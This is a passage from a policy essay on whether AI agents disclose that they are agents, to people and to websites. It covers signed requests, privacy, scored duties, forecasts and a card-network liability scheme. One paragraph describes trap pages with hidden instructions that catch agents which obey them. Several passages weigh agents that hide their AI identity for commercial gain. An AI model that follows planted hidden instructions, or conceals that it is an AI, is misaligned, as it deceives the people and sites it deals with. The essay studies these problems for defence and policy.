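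In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Heather Welch and colleagues (2022) identified more than 55,000 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when a fishing vessel that did use AIS appeared to have switched off its transponder on purpose. The gaps hid up to 6 percent of the vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. Switching off was common near the waters of Argentina and West Africa and in the north-west Pacific, where illegal fishing is a concern. Some captains were probably hiding from competitors or pirates.

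The two studies use different denominators, so they look contradictory. Suppose a quarter of fishing vessels broadcast and hide 6 percent of their activity. If all vessels are equally active, the system covers 23.5 percent of fishing (0.25 × 0.94). Ending every deliberate gap would add only 1.5 percentage points, while the vessels that never broadcast account for 75 percent of fishing.

A study of signed agent requests would probably find few lapses among companies that sign, but it would miss the agents that never sign. Remote ID data for drones similarly leaves out drones that don't broadcast.

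Websites can detect some AI agents with a trap page, which contains an instruction that a human wouldn't see and a simple bot wouldn't understand. A visitor who follows it is probably an AI agent. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), from Palisade Research, used this method on a decoy server and found 8 likely AI agents among about 8 million hacking attempts in three months. The same method on ordinary websites could estimate how many agents visit without identifying themselves, but it would miss agents cautious enough to ignore hidden instructions.

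### Privacy

An agent acts for a person, so a signal about the agent can reveal something about its user. If a million people use an assistant that signs with one company key, a website learns only that one of them has arrived, but if a programmer's own agent signs with a personal key, every website that sees the key can recognise the programmer.

Meunier and Major advise operators to tie keys to companies or roles rather than individuals, and to replace them regularly. This protects customers of large services better than people who run their own agents. Cryptographers have designed credentials, not included in the draft, that would narrow the gap by letting an agent prove that some trusted company vouches for it without revealing which user it serves.

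Some object to giving websites this power at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court together with the browser maker Mozilla and others (EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). People have always chosen their own browser, and a shop can't demand that they use one that shows more advertising. A website may also be unable to distinguish an assistant that helps a blind person shop from a commercial bot.

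Website owners can reply that they have legitimate reasons to know whether a visitor is an agent. An agent can load thousands of pages in the time a person loads ten, and it can enter stolen card numbers just as quickly. In the same comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman granted that website owners need the power to repel attacks and that they will claim more of it than they need.

A law could require agents to identify themselves but limit the reasons for which a dominant shop may refuse them. That would protect small agent companies from a shop with a competing shopping assistant. But courts would have to decide whether a shop's security reasons were genuine, an issue Apple and the European Commission have already disputed.

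### The advantage of being large

Gupta expects signing systems to produce a two-tier internet, in which only large organisations have verified status. He considers Web Bot Auth the least demanding of the four systems he compares, since an operator only has to maintain a key at a stable address, which a student could set up in an afternoon.

The cost of signing is therefore a weak objection. The harder problem is that a website that admits only ten known agents will refuse an eleventh even if its signature is valid. Few website owners will write such lists, so the default settings of a few filtering companies may determine which new agents get through. The draft states that an unsigned request is not evidence of bad intent, but it lets any owner refuse one.

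### Scores for the three duties

The scores below cover agents that companies offer to the public, at the "working" level. Software that people run themselves would score lower on every duty.

| Question | Telling a person | Telling a website | Naming the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see compliance? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Is the net cost small? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is there a checkpoint? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
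| Does the signal survive without many parties? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Can penalties reach those who must comply? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Compliance is easier to observe than the AI Agent Index might suggest. Anyone can open a chat with a company's assistant and see whether it discloses what it is. A researcher can test a shopping agent by creating a web page, sending the agent there and reading the requests it sends. It is much harder to tell whether a real, responsible company is behind a web address.

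Telling a website that its visitor is an agent scores 0 for cost because the agent may lose access to the shops its users want. It scores 1 for a checkpoint because some websites refuse agents that hide what they are. No law requires this disclosure, so no authority can penalise an agent for omitting it. The duty in the middle column so far exists only in contracts.

### Forecasts

These probabilities are inferences from the scores, the shipping record and the court case, and no source has published them. Each is the probability that at least two thirds of the group will meet the duty on 2 December 2028.

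| Group and duty | Probability | Observation that would overturn the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Company assistants that EU customers contact: notice at the start | 85% | A test in several countries finds a third of them silent |
| AI sales calls to people in the EU: notice at the start | 40% | Authorities fine several companies for silent calls, or none by the end of 2027 |
| The 30 most used browsing and shopping agents: verifiable signature by default | 35% | A very large shop admits agents only if they sign, or starts refusing all that do |
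| All agent sessions on websites: verifiable signature | 7% | Trap pages show that most agents already sign |
| All agent sessions: operator's identity confirmed by an outside body | 3% | A government or card network makes this a condition of service |

The first probability is above the range for a score of 6. Many companies labelled their assistants before the law applied, and they have little to gain from hiding that a customer service assistant is an AI. The probability for sales calls is half as high because disclosure may cost the seller most of its income.

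The compliance forecast for all website sessions is low even if large companies comply. Suppose their products account for 60 percent of sessions and other software accounts for 40 percent, with 5 percent of those other sessions signed. If every large company signed every request, only 62 percent of all sessions would be signed (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05).

Researchers can settle the first forecast by contacting 100 companies chosen at random. If 85 disclose, the true share is probably between 77 and 91 percent. The sales calls are harder to sample, because researchers have to wait for them or collect recordings from recipients. A forecast that nobody has tested by the end of 2029 should lapse.

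### Making card payments the checkpoint

Card networks could make it less profitable for AI agents to hide than to identify themselves, without waiting for a new law. They already see every card purchase, and they have used their rules to spread a technical standard before. In October 2015 the large American networks changed who paid for fraud with counterfeit cards. If a shop still couldn't read a card's chip, the shop generally bore the loss instead of the bank. This gave shops a new reason to buy chip readers, although no law required them.

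A similar rule for agents would work in three steps.

1. The operator proves its legal identity once to a bank or card network, which links that identity to the operator's public key.
2. The agent signs each payment, and the network checks the signature.
3. If an agent's purchase goes wrong and the payment had no valid signature, the operator's company bears the loss.

In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents, built on the same kind of signatures as Web Bot Auth. The rule on losses would create a reason to use it.

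Suppose an agent company earns $2 per completed purchase and its customers attempt 1,000 purchases. At the refusal rates in the earlier example, a hidden agent completes 950 and earns $1,900, while an identified one completes 700 and earns $1,400. Now suppose customers dispute 1 percent of completed purchases, at an average of $60 each. If the company has to cover those losses when its agent is hidden, it pays $570 and keeps $1,330, which is $70 less than it would earn with an identified agent.

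Identifying the agent is only slightly more profitable than hiding it. If shops refused 40 percent of identified agents instead of 30 percent, the identified agent would earn only $1,200, and hiding would again be more profitable. The rule would work best if shops also had a reason to admit signed agents, such as a guarantee from the network that they would be paid when a signed agent made a mistake.

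Card networks would often learn about agents that hide their identity from customers, because someone whose assistant ordered the wrong item will say so when asking for a refund. To act on this, the network would need a contract that binds the agent's company, which it has only if that company handles the payment or stores the card details. A browser assistant that types the card number into a shop's form might therefore avoid enforcement.

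For agents that buy things, the rule would raise the score for naming the operator from 3 to 6, adding 2 points for a checkpoint and 1 for a penalty. It would not affect agents that only read websites or talk to people. It would also give a few card networks power over which agents can shop, so the identity check would have to be cheap enough for a one-person company. Free certificates solved a similar problem for encrypted websites, but confirming that a company legally exists takes more work than confirming that someone controls a web address.
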